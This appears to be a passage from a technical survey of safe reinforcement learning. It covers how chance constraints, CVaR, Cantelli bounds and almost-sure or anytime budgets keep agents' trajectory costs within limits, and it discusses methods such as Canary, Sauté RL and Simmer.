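The occupancy measure does not determine whether a policy meets either of these limits. For example, suppose an agent acts twice in a single state with a budget of 1, each time choosing between a risky action that costs 1 and a safe action that costs 0. It can toss a coin at each step, toss once and repeat the chosen action, or toss once and then switch to the other action.

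| Policy | Total cost | Average | Probability of exceeding 1 | CVaR of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss at each step | 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1.5 |
| Toss once and repeat | 0 or 2, equally often | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Toss once and switch | always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three policies take the risky action with probability 1/2 at each step, so they have the same occupancy measure. Any formula that uses only this measure gives the same value for a policy that never exceeds the budget as for one that exceeds it half the time.

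An agent following the policy that never exceeds the budget needs to remember its first action. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) note in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* that this difficulty arises generally when a constraint covers the whole path. The best policy may then depend on the agent's history as well as its current state, and may also have to randomise.

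The example also shows that linear programming no longer works directly, because the acceptable policies do not form a convex set. Suppose the agent has no memory and takes the risky action with probability $x_1$ at the first step and $x_2$ at the second. It exceeds the budget with probability $x_1x_2$. If the limit on this probability is 10%, the choices $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are both acceptable, but the point halfway between them, $(1/2,1/2)$, gives a 25% chance of exceeding the budget.

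Some recent work on CVaR avoids this problem by limiting a different quantity. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) includes a constraint on the CVaR of the cost at a single step, weighted by the occupancy measure. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) minimises a similar quantity for systems that run indefinitely, and notes that this quantity can be the same whether costly periods are isolated or clustered. In the coin example, the worst half of all steps cost 1 under every policy. These methods can reduce the number of very costly steps, but they do not limit the total cost of a trajectory.

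### Learning from the worst trajectories

The most direct way to enforce a chance constraint is to run the policy many times and count the trajectories that break the limit. *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for quantities such as total control effort or the final distance from a target. It sorts the sampled trajectories from best to worst and checks the one at the required rank. With 100 trajectories and a permitted breach rate of 5%, roughly the 95th must be within the limit. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but a small sample can give a poor estimate of the breach rate. If 3% of all trajectories break the limit, about one in twenty batches of 100 will contain no breach.

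CVaR methods also use the size of each excess. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) reviews older CVaR methods, including one by Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) that uses the most costly trajectories in a batch to estimate how to change the policy. With a tail of 1%, only ten trajectories out of 1,000 contribute to the estimate, which makes it noisy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) explains that learning with the CVaR of the total return should take about $1/\alpha$ times as much data as ordinary learning, or a hundred times as much for a tail of 1%.

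Later methods train a critic, a network that estimates future cost from the current state and action, to predict the cost's whole distribution instead of its average. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (2021) assumed this distribution was normal, and later versions predict its quantiles. The algorithm then penalizes the policy for actions with a high predicted tail cost. This lets the algorithm learn about the tail from every step, but the result depends on the critic's accuracy in the situations with the least training data.

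A large penalty can also make the agent explore too little to discover good behaviour. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore uses a separate exploration policy that favours actions that may have high reward and low tail cost, given the uncertainty in the critics' predictions. The CVaR constraint applies to the policy the agent is learning. Optimism about cost during exploration may help the agent find a better final policy, but it is a poor way to prevent damage during training.

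The critic may also predict a different quantity from the one the owner wants to limit. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) constrains the CVaR of future cost, and combines a critic's predictions with the tail of the costs measured in recent episodes. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) limits the undiscounted cost of the whole episode, but its critic learns from discounted costs as an approximation, so a late collision counts less in the critic's predictions than in the total being limited.

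In BCPPO, Hou and colleagues instead train five cost critics on different random selections of the data and penalise actions for which the critics' estimates differ. They acknowledge that this provides no safety guarantee, and that the spread of the estimates is not the probability of a bad outcome. In the coin example, with enough data, all five estimates for tossing once and repeating would converge on the average cost of 1. The penalty would nearly vanish, although half of the trajectories would still exceed the budget.

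Experiments compared BCPPO with six other methods on five simulated tasks, in 175 training runs. The cost function gave each action a small cost and added occasional spikes. No other method achieved both a higher average reward and a lower average CVaR than BCPPO on any task. This is a modest standard, because a very cautious policy can meet it by having the lowest CVaR, however little reward it earns. On one task, pushing an object, BCPPO did at least as well as every other method on both measures.

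The amount by which any of these methods can reduce tail costs seems to depend heavily on the task. On a navigation task with many hazards, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* tested four ways of strengthening the constraint, including a critic that predicts quantiles and a penalty driven by the costliest recent episodes. Stronger penalties pushed the reward towards zero, but the worst 10% of episodes still cost at least five times the budget on average.

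The result was the opposite for two simulated running robots with a speed limit. The quantile critic brought the tail within budget without a collapse in reward, and so did an ordinary method for expected costs trained with a lower budget. Safe episodes with high reward were common in the running tasks, whereas safe episodes in the navigation tasks earned little or were too rare. The paper offers this difference as a likely but unproven explanation. If it is right, the choice of risk measure matters less than whether the agent can find behaviour that is reliably both safe and useful.

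### Bounds from averages

Rare events are hard to measure, so a designer may prefer to limit an average that guarantees a low probability of a breach. The simplest such guarantee is Markov's inequality, which applies because costs are never negative:

$$\Pr(C>d)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{d}$$

Markov's inequality guarantees that at most 5% of deliveries cost more than 25 if the average cost is at most 1.25. That condition is an ordinary constraint on expected cost, so linear programming works again. But the guarantee is very cautious. For the robot at the start of the section, the bound is 78%, while the true probability is 5%.

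For unsafe states, the usual substitute is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality:

$$\Pr(s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\text{ for some }t)\le\sum_t\Pr(s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}})$$

The right side is the expected number of steps in unsafe states, which the occupancy measure does determine. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to show that a limit on expected unsafe steps is a conservative version of the joint chance constraint. The bound counts every step of a visit, so it is loose when visits are long. If the robot enters the canteen on 1% of deliveries and stays for 50 steps each time, the bound is 50%.

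Enlarging the state removes this overcounting. Cordiano and colleagues add a flag $\xi_t$ that equals 1 as long as the system has never left the safe set, and a second flag $\psi_t$ that equals 1 only at the step when it first leaves. The second flag can equal 1 at most once per trajectory, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\psi_t\Big]=\Pr(s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\text{ for some }t)$$

For the canteen, this gives exactly 1%. The chance constraint is now an expected budget in a larger Markov decision process, whose occupancy measure includes the part of the history that the constraint depends on. For a limit on summed cost, the state would need to include the cost so far.

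Earlier work had used the first flag for trajectories of fixed length, and Cordiano and colleagues extend the idea to systems that never stop. A constant risk per step is unacceptable there, because even a 0.1% chance at every step makes a breach almost certain eventually. The probability that the first breach happens at a given step has to shrink fast enough over time that the sum over all steps stays within the limit. They show that this is possible even if random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, for example if the controller keeps pulling the system back towards a safe point and the disturbances get smaller as it approaches that point. Their algorithm avoids dangerous exploration by planning before deployment, but this requires a known model of the system.

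Cantelli's inequality uses the mean cost $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$. When $\mu<d$,

$$\Pr(C>d)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(d-\mu)^2}$$

Requiring the right side to be at most $\delta$ and rearranging gives a limit on the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation:

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta}-1}\le d$$

The multiple is 3 for a permitted breach rate of 10%, 7 for 2%, and about 10 for 1%. The inequality works well if costs vary little and stay well below the budget, but it can be even looser than Markov's when they vary a lot.

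| Cost per delivery | True probability of exceeding 25 | Markov's bound | Cantelli's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on 95% of deliveries, 200 on the rest | 5% | 78% | 98% |
| 8 or 12, equally often | 0 | 40% | 1.7% |

### Training with Cantelli's inequality

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) introduces Canary, a learning algorithm based on this inequality. The inequality gives the tightest bound possible from the mean and variance alone, with no other assumption about the distribution. The resulting Cantelli limit is stricter than a CVaR limit, because it is equivalent to limiting the worst CVaR that any distribution with that mean and variance could have. Every policy that meets the Cantelli limit therefore meets the CVaR limit with the same parameters, and every policy that meets the CVaR limit meets the chance constraint.

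Canary's main advantage is less noise. A method that counts breaches uses only the trajectories that exceed the budget, and a CVaR method uses only the worst fraction $\delta$, but Canary uses every trajectory with a non-zero cost. Tangri and Calliess show that, under some regularity assumptions, the squared noise relative to the signal is proportional to $1/(pN)$ for counting breaches, $1/(\delta N)$ for CVaR and $1/(fN)$ for Canary, where $N$ is the number of trajectories, $p$ is the breach probability and $f$ is the fraction of trajectories with any cost. If 80% of 1,000 trajectories have some cost and $\delta=0.02$, Canary uses about 800 of them and a CVaR method uses 20. The advantage disappears when costs are rare, as with falls down the stairs.

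Canary has to estimate the variance, which requires the average of $C^2$. Standard algorithms work with sums of costs over steps, and the square of a sum does not have that form. Canary gets around this by adding the running total $y_t$ to the state. Without discounting,

$$C^2=\sum_t\big(c_t^2+2y_tc_t\big)$$

In a delivery with one touch per step, the first touch adds 1 to the square and the sixth adds $1+2\times5=11$. Touches late in a bad delivery therefore add more, which discourages the policy from making a costly trajectory even worse.

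The algorithm then changes the policy in small steps, as CPO does. Each update maximises reward subject to both the Cantelli limit and a limit on the mean. If no small step can bring the mean within its limit, the update reduces the mean instead. If only the Cantelli limit cannot be met, the update gets as close to it as possible. Tangri and Calliess prove a bound on how far an update that appears to meet both limits can exceed them. The bound does not account for estimation errors, and it becomes very loose as the discount factor approaches 1.

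They tested Canary on three tasks with a permitted breach rate of 2%, training each method 30 times. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot must reach targets among hazards. IcyLake is a small grid where each visit to an icy square costs 1. Each cell below gives the average breach rate over the second half of training, the share of runs in which this rate was at most 2%, and the average reward.

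| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%, 100%, 81 | 1.1%, 87%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 87%, 0.67 |
| CPO with a CVaR limit | 3.8%, 0%, 123 | 1.5%, 87%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 53%, 0.93 |
| CVaR penalty | 4.8%, 3%, 48 | 4.5%, 47%, 7.3 | 35.4%, 0%, 1.0 |
| CPO that counts breaches | 3.0%, 0%, 203 | 6.0%, 0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 7%, 0.96 |
| No constraint | 69.4%, 0%, 1,321 | 51.2%, 0%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 0%, 1.0 |

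Canary had the lowest and steadiest breach rate on every task. On EcoAnt, however, it earned less than half the reward of the version of CPO that counts breaches, which missed the target by only one percentage point. On PointGoal, CPO with a CVaR limit succeeded in as many runs as Canary and earned somewhat more on average, though the difference is within the statistical error. In a further test on IcyLake with different permitted breach rates, Canary's actual rates settled at between a quarter and a half of those permitted.

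The proof does not fully explain these results either. In every run on EcoAnt and PointGoal, Canary's final policies were still slightly outside the Cantelli limit, so the inequality did not guarantee a breach rate of at most 2%. Most of them met the chance constraint anyway, because the inequality is so conservative. The figures also cover only the second half of training, so they exclude any earlier breaches.

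The same experiments show that assuming costs follow a normal distribution, as Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic does, can severely underestimate the probability of a breach. Tangri and Calliess put the final means and standard deviations into the formula for a normal distribution. This gave breach probabilities of about one in a billion for EcoAnt and one in ten million for PointGoal. The actual rates were about two million and 30,000 times higher, respectively.

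### A table of violation probabilities

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) bounds the probability of a breach directly rather than replacing it with an average. Its main method applies to environments with finitely many states and actions and a discounted total cost. It assumes that the learner can use a simulator to sample the next state from any state and action.

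The method begins by turning the budget into whole units. Discounted costs eventually become negligible, so it stops counting at a step $H$ after which the remaining cost can be at most a small allowance $\alpha_{\text{tail}}$. It subtracts this allowance from the budget and divides the rest into units of size $\eta$, rounding down. It rounds the charge for each action up:

$$b_0=\left\lfloor\frac{d-\alpha_{\text{tail}}}{\eta}\right\rfloor,\qquad w_t(s,a)=\left\lceil\frac{\gamma^t c(s,a)}{\eta}\right\rceil$$

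In Lu and Yi's power-grid test, the budget is 0.30, the allowance 0.005 and the unit 0.0015, so the agent starts with 196 units. An action with a cost of 0.1 uses 67 units at the first step and 57 at the next, because of discounting. The starting number of units is rounded down, and the units each action uses are rounded up. If the agent never runs out of units, its true total cost is within the budget.

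Next comes a table for each policy. Its entry $q(s,b,t)$ is the probability that the agent will run out of units if it is in state $s$ at step $t$ with $b$ units left. At the end, the entry is 1 if the units have run out and 0 otherwise. The method fills in earlier entries by working backwards:

$$q(s,b,t)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\;q\big(s',\,b-w_t(s,a),\,t+1\big)$$

where $a$ is the action that the policy takes with $b$ units left. Suppose the robot's next corridor is clear with probability 0.9 and crowded with probability 0.1. If its chance of running out of units is 2% from the clear corridor and 30% from the crowded one, the entry is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 4.8%. The calculation depends on the past only through the number of units left, which is exactly the information that was missing from the occupancy measure in the coin example.

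A learner has only estimates of the transition probabilities, so Lu and Yi replace the average with a worst case. For each state and action, they draw $n$ next states and consider every distribution reasonably consistent with the sample. The permitted distance from the observed frequencies shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log n/n$, and the set includes distributions with next states that did not appear in the sample. Each entry in the table then uses whichever of these distributions gives the highest probability of a breach. If the corridor is crowded 15% of the time in the worst case, the entry rises to 0.85 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 6.2%. This exceeds a limit of 5%, which the robot would meet under the estimated probabilities.

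The resulting upper bound is the certificate. With high probability, all of these sets contain the true transition probabilities, so the certificate is valid for every policy the method can represent. The learner can therefore use the data to choose the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that pass, without invalidating the certificate. Testing each policy separately would require new samples for each one or a correction for the enormous number of candidates. If no policy passes, the algorithm returns none.

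Lu and Yi prove how many samples this requires. Let $S$ and $A$ be the numbers of states and actions. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the total is

$$SA\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss of reward compared with the best policy whose rounded breach probability is at least $\rho$ below the limit. The term with $\varepsilon$ is the same as for unconstrained learning. The other term comes from certifying safety near the limit, and it quadruples when $\rho$ halves. Lu and Yi also prove that no algorithm of this kind can improve on this bound in the worst case, except by constant and logarithmic factors. An earlier bound by Yi, Lu and Wu for the same problem grew with the square of the number of states.

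The proof assumes that each action can lead to only a limited number of next states, and that a planner is available that finds a nearly optimal policy among those that pass. Such a planner may be impractical. Lu and Yi show that finding the best deterministic policy under a chance constraint is NP-hard, even if the agent knows the environment perfectly and nothing is random. Their argument uses the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag without exceeding a weight limit. A chain of states offers the items one by one, with each item's value as a reward, its weight as a cost, and the weight limit as the budget. A planner that solved every such chain quickly would also solve every knapsack problem quickly.

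The experiments avoid this difficulty by checking every policy on a short list. In a synthetic task with eight decision points, the agent chooses at each point between a safe action and a risky one with a higher reward, which gives 256 policies. The constraint allows at most 13% of trajectories to exceed the budget. With 1,000 samples or fewer for each state and action, the method returned no policy. With 2,000, it returned a policy in 30 of 150 trials, and with 5,000 or more, it returned one in every trial. Every policy it returned met the constraint. With eight million samples, its average reward was within 0.1% of the best on the list, while the average reward of a method that used Markov's inequality was about 11% below the best.

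The more realistic test simulates a battery on the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard model of a power grid. The battery can charge, discharge or stay idle, and the cost measures how badly the transmission lines are overloaded. The constraint allows the total cost to exceed 0.30 in at most 15% of trajectories. The method chose among 145 policies. With 1,500 samples for each of the 880 state-action pairs, it returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best of the 145 in all 60. The method based on Markov's inequality returned no policy with 10,000 samples, but always returned one with 20,000. The main benefit of the exact constraint here was that it needed fewer samples, since the best reward under Markov's inequality was only 0.2% lower.

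All 599 policies that the method returned in the grid experiment were safe, which is good evidence that the certificate works. But none of the listed policies in either experiment changed its behaviour according to the remaining budget. The tests therefore leave out policies that do, which benefit most from the table and are the hardest to search.

Lu and Yi also present a version that learns from whole trajectories without estimating transition probabilities. The policy takes its remaining units as an input, and training gradually adjusts it to earn more reward while keeping its breach rate under a tightened limit. The algorithm then runs the chosen policy on new trajectories and accepts it only if the measured breach rate plus a margin is within the original limit. In the synthetic task, the accepted policy had a true breach rate of 12.6%, against a limit of 13%. The guarantee does not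 ensure that the accepted policy is the best one, and it did not limit breaches during the 168 million training trajectories.

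## How can every trajectory be kept within its budget?

A chance constraint lets a small share of trajectories exceed the budget. An almost-sure constraint lets none of them do so, except with probability zero:

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{t}c_t\le d\Big)=1$$

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a stricter version, in which the cost so far may not exceed the budget at any step:

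$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{k}c_t\le d\ \text{ for every }k\Big)=1$$

An anytime constraint requires the cost accumulated so far to stay within the budget at every step, not only at the end. In one example, the cost is the fuel a car burns, the budget is the capacity of its tank, and refuelling counts as a negative cost. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres. A route that burns 60 litres before the first petrol station and then takes on 30 has a total cost of 30, which is within the budget, but the car runs out of fuel before it reaches the station.

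*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) replaces one constraint on the final total cost with a constraint on the running total at every step. The two differ only if costs can be negative. The number of touches never falls during a delivery, so a delivery that ends within its budget was within it at every step.

### The remaining budget

Let $z_t$ be the budget left just before step $t$. Without discounting, each cost comes straight off it. With discounting, a touch at step $t$ uses only $\gamma^t$ units of the original budget, so it is convenient to measure what is left in units of the current step:

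$$z_t=\gamma^{-t}\Big(d-\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k c_k\Big)$$

Subtracting the next cost and converting to the units of the next step gives the recursion

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=d$$

The trajectory is within its budget as long as $z_t$ never falls below zero. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 2 and touches something at steps 0, 2 and 3.

| Step | Cost at this step | Budget left before it, $\gamma=1$ | Budget left before it, $\gamma=0.75$ |
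|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 4 | – | −1 | 0.05 |

Without discounting, the third touch exceeds the budget. With $\gamma=0.75$, the three touches add up to only 1.98, so the robot stays just within it. The remaining budget also rises after step 1, when the robot touches nothing, because later touches count for less. Sootla and colleagues avoid these effects by not discounting costs in their experiments with Sauté RL.

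### Why the policy must see what is left

McMahan and Zhu prove with a two-step example that a policy that ignores past costs can be arbitrarily bad. At the first step, the agent incurs a cost of either 0 or the whole budget $d$, with equal probability, whatever it does. At the second step, it can take a safe action with no cost or reward, or a risky action with cost $d$ and a large reward $x$. An agent that remembers the first cost takes the risky action only if that cost was 0, so its expected reward is $x/2$. Without this memory, any chance of taking the risky action creates a chance that the total cost reaches $2d$, so the agent must always take the safe action and get no reward, however large $x$ is.

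A limit on expected cost doesn't keep every trajectory within its budget. The agent without memory can meet the limit by taking the risky action half the time, which brings the average cost to exactly $d$, but then one trajectory in four costs $2d$. To rule out these trajectories, the designer would have to halve the expected budget, and the agent would again earn nothing.

When every trajectory must stay within budget, an agent that remembers its costs does not need to randomize, although it may need to under an expected budget. For any randomized policy, McMahan and Zhu construct a deterministic one that has at least as high an expected reward and never incurs a higher cost than the original could. At each point, the new policy takes whichever of the original's possible actions has the highest expected reward from there on. Every trajectory it produces is one the original could have produced,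 so if the original always stays within budget, the new policy does too.

### Can a budget become a limit on each step?

Wachi and colleagues claim that one can transform a trajectory budget into a limit on each step. Since costs are never negative, the total stays within the budget exactly when no single cost exceeds what is left:

$$\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\le d\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c_t\le z_t\ \text{ for every }t$$

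The equivalence is correct, but Wachi and colleagues define the per-step problem with a fixed list of thresholds, one number for each step, and then use the remaining budget $z_t$ as the threshold. A fixed list can't replace a budget, for the same reason that no box matches a half-space. The remaining budget works because it depends on the history. With an undiscounted budget of 1, it is 0 at the second step if the robot has already touched something and 1 if it hasn't.

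For a budget on expected cost, Wachi and colleagues set the threshold at step $t$ to the average remaining budget, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[z_t]$, which depends on the policy. A policy that always touches something at the first step gets thresholds of 1 and 0, while a policy that never does gets 1 and 1, so the same list of thresholds can't be used for both.

Wachi and colleagues consider algorithms for per-step limits promising in the long run, because such limits are easier to handle and the algorithms typically guarantee safety during training as well. But an algorithm built for fixed thresholds doesn't automatically guarantee safety under a trajectory budget. It first has to handle a changing threshold. The method in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* does this by recalculating the limit at each step.

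Even with a moving threshold, the agent can reach a state where every action would exceed the budget. A robot with one touch left may use it to squeeze into a crowded lift, where somebody will bump into it whatever it does next. Squeezing in passes the check $c_t\le z_t$, but no action after that does. McMahan and Zhu show that this problem disappears if the agent always has an action with zero cost, such as waiting in an empty corner; otherwise, the agent has to plan ahead.

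### Sauté RL

Sauté RL, short for "safety augmented", changes the environment rather than the learning algorithm. A wrapper around the simulator adds the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state, scaled so that it starts at 1. Once $z_t$ falls below zero, the wrapper replaces the reward at every further step with a fixed penalty $-n$. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a policy in this environment.

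If the penalty were infinite, any policy with a chance of exceeding the budget would have an infinitely bad score, so the best policy with a finite score would solve the almost-sure problem. No algorithm can train on infinite penalties, so Sootla and colleagues use a finite penalty $n$ and prove that, under mild conditions, the best achievable score approaches that of the infinite-penalty problem as $n$ grows. For a given $n$, the best policy may still exceed the budget occasionally if the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

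Sootla and colleagues first tested the method on a pendulum that has to swing upright while avoiding a range of unsafe angles. They modified three standard algorithms and ran the trained policies on 100 trajectories. None of the modified versions exceeded the budget, while CPO and methods that adjust a penalty on expected cost sometimes did. They describe the result as safety with probability one, but the test can't establish that, because a policy with a 1% chance of exceeding its budget on each trajectory would still have a 37% chance of passing. On a harder navigation task from Safety Gym, a few trajectories did exceed the budget, and on a few others the policy gave up much of its reward to stay within it.

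In tests that removed one part of the method at a time, the agent without the penalty behaved much like one with no constraint. Without the remaining budget in its state, an agent balancing a double pendulum became too cautious, left much of its budget unspent and did the task worse. On the simpler pendulum, removing the budget from the state made little difference. All test runs there started from nearly the same position, so the agent had about the same budget left at any given time, and the time could roughly substitute for the budget. Raising the penalty $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of high-cost trajectories, but values of 10,000 and more increased it again, probably because such large penalties cause numerical trouble in training.

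Since the budget is only the starting value of $z_t$, a designer can change it without retraining. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well with 40 or 80 as policies trained for those values, though a few trajectories exceeded the limit. Drawing a random budget between 5 and 100 for each training run kept the agent within its limit more reliably. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that work through text. The budget covers steps, words processed or calls to outside software, and the agent reads its initial and remaining budget in the text it receives at each turn. The reward depends on the share of the budget used.

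Sauté RL penalises a breach only after it has happened, so the agent has to exceed its budget repeatedly before it learns not to. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not address violations during training, which they call a major problem for the field.

### Raising the budget during training

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, try to reduce these violations with a method called Simmer, which starts training with a budget well below the real one and raises it gradually. They had noticed that agents with smaller budgets had smaller spikes in cost early in training, perhaps because they quickly learn which actions are extremely unsafe. An agent with a temporary budget of 10 can also exceed it by half and still be far below a real budget of 25.

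A fixed timetable would keep raising the budget even if the agent was doing badly, so Simmer adjusts it in one of two ways. The first borrows a standard device from engineering, the proportional-integral controller. After each round of training, it computes the error $e_k$, which is the planned budget minus the cost the agent actually incurred, and changes the budget by

$$K_p\,e_k+K_i\sum_{j\le k}e_j$$

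up to a maximum step size. The sum runs over recent rounds. If the plan was 10 and the agent incurred 14, the error is −4 and pushes the budget down. The sum makes the controller respond to small errors that persist. The second way uses another small learning agent, which chooses after each round whether to lower, keep or raise the budget. It receives the highest reward for lowering the budget when costs are too high and for raising it when they are well below the limit.

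On the pendulum, both versions had substantially fewer training trajectories over the budget than Sauté RL. The controller did better, but it needs a planned schedule, while the second version computes its own. On Safety Gym tasks with a budget on average cost, a simple budget schedule from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 generally lowered the cost incurred over training, with about the same final reward as the best method without a schedule.

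Showing the agent its remaining budget also helped when only the average cost had to stay within the budget. Sootla and colleagues give the example of two safe routes through a hazardous area that cross in the middle. A robot that changes routes at the crossing may exceed its budget, so it needs to know which route it took to get there. On the pendulum, a standard method for expected costs had trouble converging, but the same method almost never exceeded the limit on average cost when its state included the remaining budget.

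Simmer has no proof of safety, and the experiments still showed an initial burst of violations. Sootla and colleagues consider this unavoidable for an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment. The method also needs more training data, because it effectively learns a series of policies, one for each budget.

### How hard it is to find the best policy

Simmer and Sauté RL both use trial and error to find a good policy. McMahan and Zhu study how hard it is to compute the best one. Under an anytime constraint this is NP-hard, so a method that is fast on every case would also quickly solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The problem is still NP-hard with a single state, two actions and no randomness, by the same knapsack argument that Lu and Yi use for chance constraints.

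With two budgets, finding any policy that meets both is NP-hard. The proof uses the puzzle of splitting a list of numbers into two piles with equal sums. At each step the agent receives the next number, and its action determines whether the number counts towards the first cost or the second. Each budget is half of the total. For the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5, both budgets are 7, and the agent meets them by putting 2 and 5 in one pile and 3 and 4 in the other. Accepting a lower reward doesn't make the problem easier, because any policy that stays within both budgets has to solve the puzzle.

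These are worst cases, and many practical problems are much easier. McMahan and Zhu's exact method lists every combination of state and running cost that the agent can reach. It permits an action only if no possible cost of that action would take the total over the budget. It then works backwards through the list to find the best action for each combination. A robot with a budget of five touches has only six possible running costs, from 0 to 5, so the list is at most six times as long as the list of states. The list can get very long when costs have many decimal places and nearly every sequence of actions leads to a different total. With two actions and 15 steps, there can be 32,768 different totals, and the exact method took about a minute on such a problem.

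Their approximation merges totals that are nearly equal. If the policy may exceed the budget by a small amount $\varepsilon$ over $H$ steps, the method rounds each cost down to a multiple of

$$\ell=\frac{\varepsilon}{H}$$

With 100 steps and $\varepsilon=1$, costs are rounded down to multiples of 0.01. This lowers each step's cost by less than 0.01, so a trajectory whose rounded cost is at most $d$ has a true cost of at most $d+1$. Rounding down never rules out a policy that meets the true budget, so the policy found earns at least as much reward as the best policy that meets it. The computing time is polynomial in the size of the problem if the number of budgets is fixed and no single cost is enormous compared with the budget or the size of the problem.

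If $d$ is a hard limit, the designer can run the same method with a budget of $d-\varepsilon$. The policy then never exceeds $d$, but its guaranteed reward is only the best achievable with $d-\varepsilon$, which can be far lower than the best achievable with $d$. For example, if the only valuable action uses exactly $d$, even a slightly smaller budget rules it out.

McMahan and Zhu compared the two versions on random knapsack problems with 10 to 50 steps, allowing an excess of 10% of the budget. The strict version earned nearly as much reward as the other, even in the worst of ten trials. The version that allows an excess solved problems with 100 steps in about two seconds. Both versions also work for an agent that has to learn the environment, but McMahan and Zhu leave open how the agent could avoid exceeding the budget while it learns.

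### When costs are random

Sometimes no policy can meet an almost-sure budget. Suppose people walk into the delivery robot at one step in 1,000, whatever it does. Over a 1,000-step delivery, that averages one touch, but about 0.06% of deliveries have six or more. No policy can keep every delivery to five touches, so the owner has to accept a chance constraint or stop counting touches that the robot didn't cause.

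Random events also complicate planning with the remaining budget. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, learn policies from recorded data, so the agent does no damage while it learns. Their method first ignores reward and estimates $Q_c^*(s,a)$, the lowest expected future cost after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then looks for the most rewarding policy that uses only actions whose estimated cost is at most the agent's remaining budget. If nothing in the environment is random, this rule permits exactly the policies that meet the budget.

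With randomness, it can leave the agent with no permitted action. Leaving discounting aside, suppose the robot has 3 units left and enters a corridor at no immediate cost. The corridor is equally likely to be clear, in which case the rest of the trip costs at least 1 on average, or crowded, in which case it costs at least 4. The expected cost is 2.5, so the rule permits entering. If the corridor turns out to be crowded, however, 3 units are not enough for any action. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore change the recursion to

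$$z_{t+1}=V_c^*(s_{t+1})+\frac{z_t-Q_c^*(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}$$

where $V_c^*(s)$ is the lowest expected future cost from state $s$. The robot now gets 1.5 units in the clear corridor and 4.5 in the crowded one. The average is still 3, and the robot always has a permitted action. But in the crowded corridor it may spend more than it really had left. The rule guarantees that the expected cost meets the budget, while single trajectories can exceed it.

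Brahmanage and Kumar tested the method on 38 simulated tasks from a standard collection of recorded data. The method kept its average cost within the budget on all of them and beat every competing method on 16. On one navigation task, the average cost was 0.79 times the budget with a reported spread of 2.10, so some results must have been far over budget.

They also trained an automated ship's pilot on about two years of recorded traffic in the Singapore Strait. In congested test scenarios, it came within 555 metres of another vessel 26% of the time, compared with 30% for the human captains, and reached its goal in 88% of attempts. One competing method came that close only 11% of the time but never reached its goal. The other ships in the simulation followed their recorded courses and did not react to the pilot, so the comparison with human captains is less certain.

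### Systems that never reset

A controller that runs indefinitely would sooner or later use up any fixed budget, unless it could avoid costs altogether. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, limit the long-run average cost instead. The quantity they add to the state is the total excess so far, $y_t$. It rises when a step costs more than the permitted average and falls when a step costs less. The agent's reward becomes

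$$r_t+\Phi(y_t)-\Phi(y_{t+1})$$

where $\Phi$ is zero if there is no excess, rises slowly at first and then grows in a straight line. Going further over the limit costs the agent reward, and coming back earns it a refund. When the rewards are added up, all the intermediate terms cancel, so the agent pays only for the excess that remains at the end. Sauté RL's penalty can be enormous by comparison, whereas here the charge for a single step is always moderate, which the proof requires.

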